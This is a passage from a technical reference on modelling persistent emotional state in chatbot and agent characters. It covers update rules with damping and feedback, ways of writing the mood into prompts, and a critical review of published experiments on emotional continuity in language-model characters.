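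Other models of emotion separate the pull back to a baseline from the damping of fluctuations. *A Latent Oscillator Measurement Model to Simulate Emotional-Expression Score Dynamics in Video* (2026) follows psychological research in describing these as two tendencies. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023) models the emotions of video-game characters as a weight on a spring. With a damping ratio of 1, the emotion returns to normal as fast as it can without overshooting, and with lower ratios it swings back and forth. On that scale, Subaharan's rule has a ratio of about 0.23 at μ = 0.8 and 0.11 at μ = 0.95, so more "inertia" means less damping.

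The older of the two mood systems that Fang and colleagues describe for their AI companion is also a spring model:

```
m·e″ = (sum of forces) − k(e − e₀) − c·e′
```

Here e is the mood, e′ its speed and e″ its acceleration. Events act as forces, m is the mass, k is the strength of the pull back to a baseline e₀ set by personality, and c is the damping that slows the mood down. The mood returns without overshooting if c² is at least 4mk. When memories are recalled, the program averages their emotional coordinates, weighted by importance, and applies a force in that direction for eight seconds. This force doesn't depend on the current mood, so a mildly pleasant memory can make a delighted companion even happier. Fang and colleagues report that their code departed in places from the behaviour they intended, which is a drawback of a rule with so many parts.

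### When the estimator reads the model's replies

The calculations so far leave out the feedback loop that arises when the estimator also reads the model's replies, as it does in Subaharan's system.

Suppose the estimate gives a weight w to the user's message, which has valence x, and a weight 1 − w to the reply. Suppose also that the reply's valence is g times the current state, so g measures how strongly the state prompt affects the model's tone. Smoothing then becomes:

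```
â(t)   = w·x(t) + (1 − w)·g·a(t)
a(t+1) = [1 − α(1 − (1 − w)g)]·a(t) + α·w·x(t)
```

The expression in square brackets is the share of the old state that survives each turn. With α = 0.3, w = 0.5 and g = 0.8, it is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 instead of 0.70. The half-life rises from 1.9 turns to 3.5, although the designer has not touched α. Other values of g, with the same α and w, give:

| g | Share of the old state kept | Half-life (turns) |
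|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.925 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 1.00 | never halves |
| 2.5 | 1.075 | grows, doubling in 9.6 turns |

A negative g describes a model that becomes more apologetic or soothing as the state gets worse, which speeds up recovery.

The loop runs away when (1 − w)g is greater than 1. With equal weights, the reply must be more than twice as emotional as the state for this to happen. If the estimator reads only the replies, any g above 1 is enough. Lowering α slows the runaway but can't prevent it. The same condition applies with momentum, where feedback below this threshold mainly lengthens the swings. At μ = 0.8, w = 0.5 and g = 0.8, a full swing takes 17.9 turns, compared with 13.6 without feedback.

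The runaway stops because a reply can't score below −1. With g = 2.5 and equal weights, if the user has gone back to writing neutral messages, a slightly negative state falls until the replies score −1, and it settles at −0.5. The character is then as harsh as it can be towards a user who is being civil. The state stays negative unless the user's messages average above 0.2, so mild friendliness isn't enough to reverse it.

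Even well below that threshold, the model's normal manner can shift the state. An assistant's standard politeness might give its replies a valence of 0.3 even when the state is neutral. If so, with a neutral user and the values from the worked example, the resting state is 0.25.

A developer can estimate g before deploying a system. Subaharan gave the model one fixed prompt under several fixed affect states and noted differences in tone. Scoring such replies would give an estimate of g. For example, if states of −0.5 and 0.5 produce replies with average valences of −0.1 and 0.3, g is about 0.4. The weight w is harder to estimate when a word list scores the user's message and the reply together, because the text with more emotional words counts for more. Scoring only the user's message removes this loop.

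Durupinar's simulation has a similar loop because the appraisal prompt includes the current state. If half of the current state passed into the target, a smoothing factor of 0.5 would keep 75% of the state after each appraisal instead of 50%, and the half-life would rise from 1 appraisal to 2.4.

### Emotional inertia in people

Subaharan justifies momentum partly by comparison with people, whose feelings don't normally flip from one moment to the next. Psychologists study this as "emotional inertia", which *Emotional Inertia and Psychological Maladjustment* (Kuppens, Allen and Sheeber, 2010) defines as the degree to which emotional states resist change. The paper reports two studies in which people with low self-esteem or depression had higher inertia than others, in both positive and negative emotions, so its findings don't suggest that more inertia is better.

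The psychological measure also differs from μ. Researchers ask people to rate their feelings repeatedly and calculate a coefficient for how well each rating predicts the next. *Get Over It! A Multilevel Threshold Autoregressive Model for State-Dependent Affect Regulation* explains that a high coefficient means a person takes longer to recover after an event. The equivalent in a chatbot is 1 − α in the smoothing rule, or 0.7 when α is 0.3. Momentum with μ = 0.8 would score 0.89 on this measure if the estimates were unrelated from turn to turn, but the score would not show the overshoot.

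In everyday life, a bad mood may last because bad things keep happening. Koval, Sütterlin and Kuppens (2016), in *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, controlled for this by showing the same ten film clips in the same order to 100 students, and then to another 202. The students rated their feelings 21 times. Higher inertia still went with lower well-being, more clearly for negative emotions than for positive ones. *What happens at night?* notes that several studies have failed to find a link between inertia and depression.

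A chatbot character's mood can also look persistent under plain replacement only because the user stays angry for eight turns, so a fair comparison of update rules has to use the same script for each. Human coefficients can't simply be copied into α, because they depend on the time between ratings, and a turn of conversation may take five seconds or five hours.

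## Writing the state into the prompt

The update rule produces three numbers, but a model receives text, so the program has to express the state in words or digits. Take a state with valence −0.4, arousal 0.6 and dominance 0.2, which a short-tempered support agent might have after several rude messages. A developer could write it in at least five ways:

| Form | State prompt | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
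| Raw numbers | "Valence −0.4, arousal 0.6, dominance 0.2, each from −1 to 1." | Nothing, but the model has to work out how −0.4 should sound |
| Emotion word | "You are angry." | The strength, and the difference between this state and other kinds of anger |
| Graded description | "You are fairly displeased, fairly agitated and slightly in control." | Small differences within each grade |
| Example replies | "Match this tone: 'Third time now. Which order number?'" | The position on each scale, since the model has to guess which features to copy |
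| Behaviour | "Keep sentences under 12 words. Don't apologise. Ask directly for what you need." | The emotion itself, since a cheerful person in a hurry might write the same way |

An emotion word also adds meaning that the numbers lack. Anger usually has a target, so a model playing an angry character may blame someone, while the numbers represent only unpleasant agitation with some sense of control. Example replies also add unwanted content. The one in the table could lead the agent to ask for an order number the customer has already given.

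An advantage of instructions about behaviour is that some of them can change gradually. For example, a program could set the longest allowed sentence to 18 − 10 × arousal words, which gives 12 words at an arousal of 0.6 and 15 at 0.3. The program can check whether the model complied by counting the words in each sentence of the reply.

### Turning numbers into words

One way to find an emotion word is to pick the emotion whose coordinates are nearest to the state. *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (2021) lists coordinates for six emotions and a neutral state, based on ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. The four nearest to the example state are:

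| Emotion | Valence, arousal, dominance | Distance from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | (−0.51, 0.59, 0.25) | 0.12 |
| Disgust | (−0.60, 0.35, 0.11) | 0.33 |
| Fear | (−0.62, 0.82, −0.43) | 0.70 |
| Neutral | (0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |

Anger is clearly the best match at first. If the mood then fades evenly towards neutral, the nearest emotion stays anger until the state has dropped to 65% of its original strength, then becomes disgust, and at 52% becomes neutral. With the two-hour half-life from the simulated town, the character would be angry for 75 minutes, disgusted for the next 37 and then neutral, although its mood only faded.

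A longer list of words makes the steps smaller. *EPIG* (2026), a method for writing prompts for image generators, uses the NRC lexicon, which gives human ratings of individual words for valence, arousal and dominance. EPIG ranks the words by distance from the target and puts the nearest few into the prompt, but it measures distance only in valence and arousal. That would be risky for a chatbot, because without dominance the distance from the example state to fear falls from 0.70 to 0.31, slightly less than the distance to disgust.

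Fu and colleagues use 264,705 short clips of podcast speech as reference points. Human annotators rated each clip on the three scales and labelled its main emotion. The program finds the three clips nearest to an agent's state and keeps all their labels. A language model then combines the labels with the agent's personality and recent events into a short paragraph. John, the pharmacist who worried about prices, ended his conversation at (−0.07, 0.69, 0.44), with the labels "contempt" and "surprise". His paragraph describes contempt "laced with surprised optimism", though the optimism apparently came from the model rather than the labels. Fu and colleagues still say these descriptions kept their agents' emotions more consistent than raw coordinates did.

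A simpler method divides each scale into bands. The graded description in the first table uses these:

| Distance from zero | Wording |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Leave the scale out |
| 0.1 to 0.35 | "slightly" |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | "fairly" |
| Above 0.65 | "very" |

Valences of −0.36 and −0.64 get the same wording, but −0.34 gets a different one. The state can therefore change smoothly while the prompt changes abruptly. If the customer sends four neutral messages, smoothing with α = 0.3 moves valence from −0.40 to −0.28, −0.20, −0.14 and then −0.096. The prompt changes from "fairly displeased" to "slightly displeased" after the first message, stays the same for the next two, and no longer mentions displeasure after the fourth.

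Crossing some boundaries between labels changes the described emotion more than crossing others. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) pairs 15 labels with five levels of valence and three of arousal. Its table converts labels into numbers, but a program could also use it to convert numbers into labels. With evenly spaced levels, the example state would become "somewhat jittery". If arousal then fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the label would change to "somewhat sad".

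When a value is near the edge of a band, small errors in the estimates can also make the word flip back and forth. The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for entering and leaving a band. For example, the program could switch to "fairly" when the value rises above 0.40 and back to "slightly" only when it falls below 0.30. Adding the number next to the word would preserve differences within a band, provided the model can use them.

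### Ishikawa and Yoshino's test

Ishikawa and Yoshino's *AI with Emotions* (2025) was an early test of whether models can follow an emotional state given as raw numbers. It left out dominance and used 12 pairs of valence and arousal values, such as (1, 0), (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87), spaced 30° apart around Russell's circle. The system prompt told the model to play a character in an emotional state from Russell's circumplex model, gave the two values with their ranges, and asked for a few sentences. The user message was one of ten open questions, such as "What does freedom mean to you?" Each of the nine models therefore wrote 120 answers.

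A separate classifier, trained on Reddit comments, assigned an emotion label to each answer. Ishikawa and Yoshino had matched its 27 emotions to terms on Russell's circle, so each label had a direction. They scored an answer by the cosine of the angle between the direction they had asked for and the one the classifier found:

```
similarity = cos(requested angle − detected angle)
```

A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite emotion. The average similarity across the classifier's emotion labels, 0.061, served as a rough baseline. The classifier limited how high the scores could go, because its choices on comments that people had labelled had an average similarity of only 0.680 to the correct labels.

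They also repeated the test with 12 emotion words in place of the numbers, and told the models not to use the word itself in the answer. The average scores were:

| Model | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.542 | 0.434 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.528 | 0.555 |
| Command R+ | 0.456 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.439 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.395 |
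| Llama 3 8B | 0.319 | 0.589 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.147 | 0.524 |

All nine models beat the baseline with numbers, but the best scores were only a little above 0.5, which corresponds to an error of about 60°, or two of the twelve steps around the circle. GPT-3.5 turbo did badly with numbers and well with words, so it could evidently express the emotions but had trouble working out which emotion the numbers meant. The much smaller Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern less strongly. Four models scored higher with numbers and five with words, but many of these differences are small, and GPT-4's scores with numbers ranged from 0.214 to 0.738 depending on the question.

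The test has a larger gap for anyone who wants to control a gradually changing mood. All 12 points lie at a distance of 1 from neutral, so Ishikawa and Yoshino tested the kind of emotion but not its intensity. The example state points in almost the same direction as one of their points, (−0.5, 0.87), but is less intense. Cosine similarity ignores that difference, so mild irritation and fury would get the same score if they lay in the same direction.

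Without dominance, the scoring also barely separates anger from fear. It places fear at about (−0.48, 0.88), so a frightened answer to that same point would score 0.999.

### Words, grades and numbers in later tests

Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, had people rather than a classifier judge the results. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B three keywords and one of 18 emotions, and asked for a sentence. They expressed the emotion as a word, an emoji, three numbers from −5 to 5, or three bands from "very low" to "very high".

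Participants saw an emotion in one of these forms and picked the best-fitting of four sentences, one generated from each form. If they chose at random, 25% of their choices would match the form they saw. Participants who saw a word chose the sentence generated from it 62% of the time with GPT-4 and 58% with Llama. For bands, the match rates were 52% and 31%, and numbers matched poorly.

That result reflects the readers as much as the models, because people in the numeric group had to interpret the numbers too. The bands also contained information that the numbers lacked. In the published table, an arousal of 2.5 counts as "very high" for surprise but "high" for anger. The study is decent evidence for using words, which Fazzi and colleagues also preferred in their dialogue experiments, but weaker evidence that models can't read numbers. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*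 cites the study for the claim that prompts are insensitive to numerical values, yet reports a correlation of 0.94 between target and measured valence for its own prompt baseline.

Tests from 2026 examine numbers and grades more directly, though mostly on small models. In *VA-DPO*, Kim (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond with a given valence and arousal, and scored 1,000 replies with a trained regression model. The correlation between requested and measured affect was 0.80 for valence and 0.46 for arousal. Adding four example replies raised these to 0.85 and 0.59. But each target was the human rating of the sentence the model was answering, so a model that ignored the numbers and matched the sentence's tone would also have achieved some correlation.

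Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, removed this problem by keeping the messages fixed while moving the target from −1 to 1. They measured the slope of the replies' affect against the target, which they call gain. A gain of 1 means the reply changes as much as the request. Even after training to follow such targets, Llama 3.1 8B reached a gain of only 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. The correlation for valence was 0.94, so the replies moved in the right direction, but the low gain shows they moved much less than requested. Replacing the written numbers with learned vectors didn't help, which suggests writing the target as a number was not the main obstacle.

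Gain is the quantity g in the feedback calculation. With α = 0.3 and equal weights for the user's message and the reply, a gain of 0.26 lengthens the half-life only from 1.9 turns to 2.3. Feedback this weak will not make the model's mood escalate on its own.

Graded words also seem to control intensity poorly. In a small test, *SENSESHIFT* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini for stories with positive, negative or neutral endings, with and without the word "very". Adding "very" barely changed the endings' VADER scores. VADER relies on a word list, so it is a crude measure of a story's tone, but the result fits a broader comparison on four models. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2026) found prompting "consistently effective but limited in intensity control". If a model treats "sad" and "very sad" alike, moving the state from one band to the other changes the prompt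 without changing the tone.

None of this shows how well the strongest current models follow numbers. A developer can find out by estimating g for the chosen model, once with numbers and once with graded words, because Ishikawa and Yoshino found that the better format varied by model.

### Where the state prompt goes

A program can put the state in the system prompt, at the start, or next to the latest message, at the end. In the system prompt, the program can overwrite the old state so that only one version exists. But after forty messages, the state is far from the reply it should influence. Changing it can also make each turn slower and more expensive. Many services save the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. If the state near the start changes, the model has to process everything after it again.

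Putting the state next to the latest message avoids both problems, but the model may mistake the character's mood for the user's. "Mood: fairly displeased" at the end of a complaint could describe either the character or the user, so the state prompt should specify whose mood it is.

In Hume AI's *Prompt Engineering for EVI*, a guide to the company's voice assistant, the system prompt explains how to respond to emotional cues, and the program adds the current cues to every user message, for example {very happy, quite anxious, moderately amused}. These cues describe the user's voice, but a character's state could be handled the same way, with fixed instructions at the start and current values at the end. Graded words like these can be ambiguous. In Hume's format, "quite anxious" means that the user is quite likely to be anxious, but most people would take it to mean fairly strong anxiety.

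Sending a short state prompt every turn is simpler than sending one only when its wording changes, and it lets the program remove the old one. Waiting for a change saves some text, but with bands the wording may stay the same for many turns, and the last state prompt moves further back with every message. The program also has to keep that prompt in the history, or the character would have no stated mood on the turns in between.

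### Old state prompts in the history

The pseudocode at the start of this reference removes each state prompt after use, since it adds only the message and the reply to the history. If the last line also stored the state prompt, the old moods would pile up:

```
history = history + message + state_prompt(state) + reply
```

After an eight-turn quarrel and two friendly messages, the history might contain eight statements that the agent is angry and two that it is calming down. Nothing marks the first eight as out of date. The model may well follow the newest statement, but if the older ones also influence it, its tone will change more slowly than the update rule specifies. The developer wouldn't see this delay in the stored numbers.

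In the refund example, valence was −0.15 after the first complaint, −0.26 after the second and −0.06 after the thanks. If a model gave equal weight to all three state prompts, its reply to the thanks would reflect an average of −0.16, so the customer would get about the same tone as after the first complaint.

Removing old state prompts doesn't remove the old tone, because the agent's curt replies are still in the transcript and models tend to continue their earlier behaviour. Removing the prompts also removes the explanation for those replies. If the history matters, the program can put it into the current state prompt, for example "You were angry earlier and are calming down." Croissant and colleagues deliberately kept every earlier emotion in their game, which makes sense for a record of how a character's feelings developed. Such a record needs turn numbers or dates to show which mood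 is current.

A developer can test whether old state prompts affect a particular model by replaying the same conversation with and without them and comparing the final replies.

### Announcing the mood instead of expressing it

A model that receives "You are fairly displeased" may write, "I'm feeling fairly displeased right now." This follows the prompt in a sense, but few support agents talk this way. If the prompt contains raw numbers, the model might even tell a customer its own valence score. Fu and colleagues suspect a related problem in smaller models, which may treat a description of an emotion as an instruction to exaggerate it.

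The common way to keep the model from naming its assigned emotion is to forbid it in the prompt. In its sample prompt, Hume tells the model not to repeat or mention the emotional cues. In their prompt for emotion words, Choudhury and colleagues told the model to express the sentiment in another way. A total ban causes trouble when a user asks, "Are you annoyed with me?", so the instruction needs an exception for direct questions. Instructions about behaviour, such as "keep sentences short", largely avoid the problem because they give the model no emotion to name.

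Automatic scoring can miss replies that announce an emotion, or even score them higher. In one of Kim and Khalid's examples, a reply to news about autism research, training for stronger emotion changed "a very encouraging development" to "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough", and the measured valence rose from 0.23 to 0.37. The second reply is warmer, but some of the increase may come from the word "thrilled" alone. To help detect announcements, a program can count how often words from the state prompt appear in the replies.

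For the example state, a state prompt that deals with these problems could look like this:

```
The support agent's current mood (replaces any earlier mood):
fairly displeased, fairly agitated, slightly in control.
Keep sentences under 12 words. Ask directly for what you need.
Don't describe this mood unless the customer asks about it.
```

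## Tests of complete systems

A test of a complete system can measure the numbers the program stores or the replies the model writes. Evidence that the method works has to come from the replies, preferably from ratings by people who can't see the state, because the stored numbers can change as expected without affecting the model. Suppose a support program updates its affect state through an angry exchange, but a bug keeps the state prompt from reaching the model. The update rule still lowers the stored valence with each complaint and raises it after the apology, but the replies are the same as they would be without any state.

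### A hostile script and four update rules

Subaharan ran one 25-turn philosophical conversation under four conditions, five times each with different random seeds. A fixed script turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The "stateless" condition recalculated affect from scratch every turn, the "first-order" condition kept a state without momentum, and the other two used momentum with μ = 0.8 and μ = 0.95.

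Both outcome measures come from the stored valence. Recovery is the first turn with valence above zero after the lowest point. If valence runs 0.1, −0.4, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, the lowest point is turn 3 and recovery comes at turn 5.

Hysteresis measures how the recovery differs from the descent. The calculation splits the curve at its lowest point, stretches or compresses the recovery to the length of the descent, subtracts the descent from the recovery point by point, and adds up the differences. Here the descent is 0.1, −0.4, −0.6 and the recovery is −0.6, −0.2, 0.1. The differences are −0.7, 0.2 and 0.7, so the hysteresis is 0.2. Subaharan treats a value of zero as a sign that the process has no memory.

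The fourth column below is calculated from the update rule alone, not taken from reported results. The inputs are five neutral turns followed by the quarrel and reconciliation from the earlier momentum table (estimates of −1, then 1).

| Condition | Runs that recovered | Reported recovery turn | Turn predicted by the rule | Reported hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 of 5 | none | 14 | 0 |
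| First-order, μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 14 | 4.36 |
| Momentum, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 15 | 6.85 |
| Momentum, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | none | 20 | 21.19 |

Subaharan concludes that a stored state makes recovery possible and that too much inertia prevents it. The apparent evidence for storage is the difference between the first two rows, from no recoveries to five. But in the first-order condition each new estimate fully replaced the old state (α = 1), so the state was just the stateless estimate one turn late, and that delay can't explain the difference. The other difference is that the first-order condition fed its state back into the prompt, which the stateless one apparently did not.

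The state prompt may therefore have changed the replies enough to change their VADER scores, which would be evidence of an effect on the text. But the stateless log may have failed to record the estimates. Valence in that condition stayed near zero throughout, which is odd for VADER, since three uses of "good" in a reply are enough for a score of 0.83. A log of all zeros would produce the first row of the table.

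The hysteresis figures also have problems. A process without memory can score above zero. With the clean inputs used for the predictions, a state that copies each estimate immediately gets about 2.2, because the script differs before and after its lowest point. The figure of 21.19 is hard to reconcile with the published formula. If valence never gets above zero after its minimum, the gaps can't add up to more than the total depth of the descent. Even if every estimate from turn 6 onwards were −1, that total would be only 12.3 at μ = 0.95, so the program probably calculated something slightly different.

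### Recovery times and the update rule

At μ = 0.8, the reported recovery comes one turn earlier than predicted. Uneven estimates could explain this. If the first four hostile turns scored −1 and the next four scored 0, valence would be back to −0.17 at turn 13 and reach 0.40 at turn 14.

The result at μ = 0.95 is more puzzling. Weak scores for the friendly messages wouldn't by themselves prevent recovery, because the state oscillates. Even if every turn from 14 onwards scored zero, valence would swing above zero at turn 23, or at turn 25 if the opening turns had been strongly pleasant (0.8). For valence to stay below zero in all five runs, either the estimates must have remained negative on balance after the user became friendly, or the code must differ from the published rule.

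If the estimates did stay negative, the negativity most likely came from the model's own replies, since the user was being conciliatory. The failure to recover could then be the experiment's best evidence that the state prompt changed what the model wrote.

The fixed script of user messages probably drove the state in Subaharan's five runs. If so, the curves mostly describe the script and the arithmetic of the update rules. Subaharan omitted error bars because the runs hardly differed, and takes this to mean that the update rules govern the behaviour reliably. But different seeds produce different replies, and the estimator scored those replies together with the user's messages. If the replies had much influence on the state, the five runs should have drifted apart a little.

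The only direct check on the text was the trial of one prompt under several fixed states. Subaharan describes differences in tone, assertiveness and conciliatory language, but reports no ratings or counts. The experiment also did not include a comparison with a persona prompt such as "You take a few turns to forgive rudeness," which might have produced the same replies without any stored numbers.

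Subaharan logged the transcript, the state and the estimate for every turn, so researchers could settle much of this without rerunning the experiment. Raters who don't know the condition could score only the replies. A new run could also calculate the state as usual but hide it from the model. If valence still followed the same curve, the curve would not be evidence about the model's tone.

### A simulated town

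Fu and colleagues judged conversations rather than stored numbers. Each run of their 25-agent town lasted 36 steps, or twelve simulated hours. With the two-hour half-life, a mood from the start of the day decayed to about 1.6% of its initial strength by the end, so a grudge could last all day only through memories or new emotional updates.

The comparison system was the original Generative Agents program from 2023, in which simulated townspeople have memories and plans but no stored emotion. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) scored the conversations. Continuity meant that an agent's emotional stance stayed coherent over time, including from one meeting to the next. The table gives the average of the three judges' scores, on scales from 0 to 10, before and after the change to the emotional system:

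| Criterion | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 2.3 → 4.9 | 2.3 → 6.6 | 5.4 → 5.9 |
| Believability | 5.4 → 4.4 | 5.0 → 8.2 | 5.3 → 7.6 |
| Empathy | 5.1 → 6.3 | 5.2 → 6.7 | 5.9 → 5.6 |
| Emotional appropriateness | 5.7 → 6.3 | 5.8 → 8.7 | 6.3 → 7.9 |
| Communication | 6.8 → 7.7 | 6.5 → 9.3 | 6.9 → 8.8 |

GPT-5.2's continuity improved greatly, although the published percentages (up to 316%) make the gain look even larger because the starting scores were so low. Grok started with fairly good continuity and gained little. One of the three judges scored it lower with the emotional system than without.

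Believability rose by 35–85% for GPT-5.2, depending on the judge, and fell by 7–26% for GPT-4o mini. All three judges also rated Grok 4–8% less empathetic. Fu and colleagues suggest that Grok's own mood may influence its replies so much that it responds less to the other agent's mood. That could matter for a support agent, because the customer's mood is usually more important than the agent's.

These changes appear in the text, so they are better evidence than stored valence, but their cause is hard to identify. The emotional system also labels memories with emotions, retrieves those memories, reflects on events and writes a paragraph about the agent's feelings. The 2023 program has memories and reflection, but none of these emotional additions. GPT-5.2 gained almost three points on communication, which covers clarity, responsiveness and turn-taking. A persistent mood doesn't obviously improve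 clarity, so the richer prompts probably contributed.

Some scores for obeying social rules also got worse. With Sonnet as judge, GPT-5.2's penalty grew from −0.12 to −0.58 on a scale that runs down to −10. Fu and colleagues regard minor rule-breaking as realistic. That may be true in a simulated town, but it would be a poor reason to accept rudeness from a support agent.

Graduate-level linguists scored a subset of the conversations. They agreed very well with one another on continuity (0.871, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on empathy (0.575). Their agreement with Sonnet was 0.825 when all the criteria were pooled, but no higher than 0.732 on any one criterion. Pooling can raise agreement simply because all the raters give some criteria higher scores than others. The paper uses the human scores to check Sonnet's, and does not report whether the linguists preferred the emotional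 system.

### Removing one component at a time

Fu and colleagues also removed four parts of the system in turn, using Kimi K2 as the model and Sonnet 4.5 as the only judge. The table shows how the scores changed after each removal, according to their interpretation:

| Part removed | Continuity | Believability | Empathy | Appropriateness | Communication | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
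| Link from mood to memory and prompts | −1.72 | −0.11 | +0.50 | +0.78 | −0.28 | +1.50 |
| Decay | +0.11 | −1.22 | +0.28 | +1.61 | −1.11 | +0.11 |
| Written description (raw coordinates instead) | −1.94 | +0.67 | +0.44 | +1.61 | +0.39 | +1.94 |
| Labels from the nearest speech clips | +0.29 | −1.41 | +0.35 | −0.18 | −0.76 | +0.65 |

In the third row, raw coordinates made continuity almost two points worse than a description of the mood in words but improved the other five scores, so the description is not clearly better. A designer who mainly wants a character that holds a grudge would choose the description, while one who wants polite, believable conversation might choose the coordinates.

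However, the direction of these differences is uncertain. The table's caption defines them as the full system minus the reduced one, which would reverse every sign, while a note beside the table and the discussion support the reading above. In the main results, Kimi with the full system averaged 8.80 out of 10 for appropriateness with the same judge. An increase of 1.61 would exceed the maximum, so either the ablation used conversations that started with lower scores or the signs are wrong.

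The sample was probably small, too. Every difference in the first three rows is a multiple of 1/18, and every difference in the last row is a multiple of 1/17, rounded to two decimals, as one would expect from whole-number scores on about 18 conversations. With one model, one judge and so few conversations, the ablations are useful mainly as ideas for a larger test.

### Simpler alternatives to a stored state

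A fair test of a stored state compares it with a simpler method that uses the same information. Fang and colleagues did this with DyAffect, which tracks the user's affect by storing its current level and trend. The system reacts faster when confidence in an estimate is high or the user's mood changes abruptly. They compared it with the estimate from the latest message alone and with a weighted average of the latest three estimates.

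The researchers wrote 96 scenarios and started from the same basic reply for every method. They edited that reply only where two methods led to different plans for responding. A language model then picked the better reply from each pair, shown in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same reply both times.

DyAffect won 17 comparisons and lost 2 against using the latest message alone, with 19 undecided. Against the three-message average, it won 12 and lost 20, with 28 undecided. Recent emotional history therefore seems useful, but DyAffect's more elaborate state had no measurable advantage over a plain average. In the second comparison, the judge's choices changed with presentation order in about 27% of pairs, so the test doesn't establish which method is better.

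This result is less surprising given that smoothing with α = 0.3 puts 66% of its weight on the latest three messages, so a simple stored state and a three-message average will often be close. They differ more when a mood is supposed to last for ten or twenty turns, as when a companion holds a grudge. DyAffect's test doesn't cover that case, because it concerned how to respond to the user's mood.

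Another simple alternative is to describe the character's emotions once, without updating the description. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared this with turn-by-turn control for simulated patients receiving bad news about their cancer. One version had only a patient profile, and a second added a fixed description of how such patients may react. In the third, another language model estimated the patient's emotional intensity and composure after each turn, on scales from 1 to 5, and set targets for the next reply. This third version had no fixed update formula, so the comparison tests changing instructions in general more than any particular update rule.

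Each version held 15-turn conversations as 20 different patients. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly four reactions appeared in each conversation, from 1 (absent) to 5 (dominant). With GPT-4o mini playing the patient, the averages were:

| Reaction | Profile only | Fixed emotion prompt | Turn-by-turn control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2.45 | 3.03 | 3.70 |
| Fear | 3.43 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Loss of composure | 2.00 | 2.72 | 3.52 |
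| Mixed feelings | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.62 |

Turn-by-turn control scored highest on all four, but most of the gain for fear came from the fixed prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fixed prompt scored higher than turn-by-turn control for shock, at 4.37 against 4.22.

These scores measure how much emotion the patient shows, although Wu and colleagues call them measures of emotional realism. A patient who was terrified throughout would get full marks for fear. The judge also gave one score for the whole conversation, so the results don't show whether the emotions rose and fell at believable moments. Making them do so is the main reason to update them every turn.

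### Tests with people

*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real use. It tested Auri, a companion that chatted with students aged 18 to 26 on a messaging app. Auri stored values for valence, arousal and physical energy, which changed with the conversation and with invented activities such as meals, work and sleep. The program converted these values into tone labels, such as "tired", and added them to the prompt. The values also influenced what Auri did next.

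In the main part of the study, 54 participants used Auri for two weeks. Qin and colleagues randomly assigned them to a full version or to one of three versions with a part missing, then gave everyone the full version in the second week. At the end of each week, participants rated how their own mood changed after talking to Auri (1 to 5, with 3 for no change) and how well its responses suited the situation (1 to 4). The two most relevant groups compare as follows:

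| Group | Own mood, week 1 → week 2 | Suitable responses, week 1 → week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full version both weeks (12 people) | 3.17 → 3.83 | 2.50 → 2.67 |
| No emotion component in week 1 (15 people) | 3.20 → 3.93 | 2.27 → 2.67 |

The researchers take the second group's improvement in mood as a sign that restoring the emotion component helped. But people who had the full version all along improved almost as much (0.66 points versus 0.73). The first week is a cleaner comparison, and average mood ratings were practically the same with and without the component. Suitability ratings differed more, and in the expected direction, but the analysis found no reliable difference between groups. With groups of 12 and 15 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

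Another 42 participants tried both the full Auri and a basic version that remembered facts but had no emotional state or simulated daily life. Their ratings of emotional experience averaged 3.67 for the full version and 3.24 for the basic one (p = 0.004). Qin and colleagues varied the order in which people used the two versions, which reduces the risk that order explains the result. But participants spent five days with the full version and only two with the basic one, and the full version also posted pictures and shared stories about its day. The higher ratings could come from any of these differences.

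The interview results are more encouraging. Of 18 people interviewed, 16 described breaks in continuity, including forgetfulness and sudden changes of subject or mood, when they used a version with parts missing. One said, "The shift from sad to happy was jarring." So abrupt changes of tone bother some users, though we can't tell from the ratings whether a stored mood fixes them.

Expert raters can examine the state and the text separately. *CPM-MultiAgent* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient for nursing students. The program stores ten emotions for the patient, each with a value from 1 to 5. After each message, several language-model agents work out what it means for the patient's concerns, and the program adds the resulting changes to the old values. The study used 39 student conversations and 120 prepared cases, with 12 nursing experts as raters.

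The experts rated separately whether each emotional update was plausible and how well the patient's behaviour expressed it. Separate ratings can reveal a system that stores a sensible emotion but writes a reply that doesn't fit it. In the blind comparison of Cai and colleagues' system with other methods, however, the experts judged only the updates and the reasoning behind them. All the other methods also produced updates, so the comparison can show which way of calculating a state is more convincing, but not whether storing a state makes patients more realistic.

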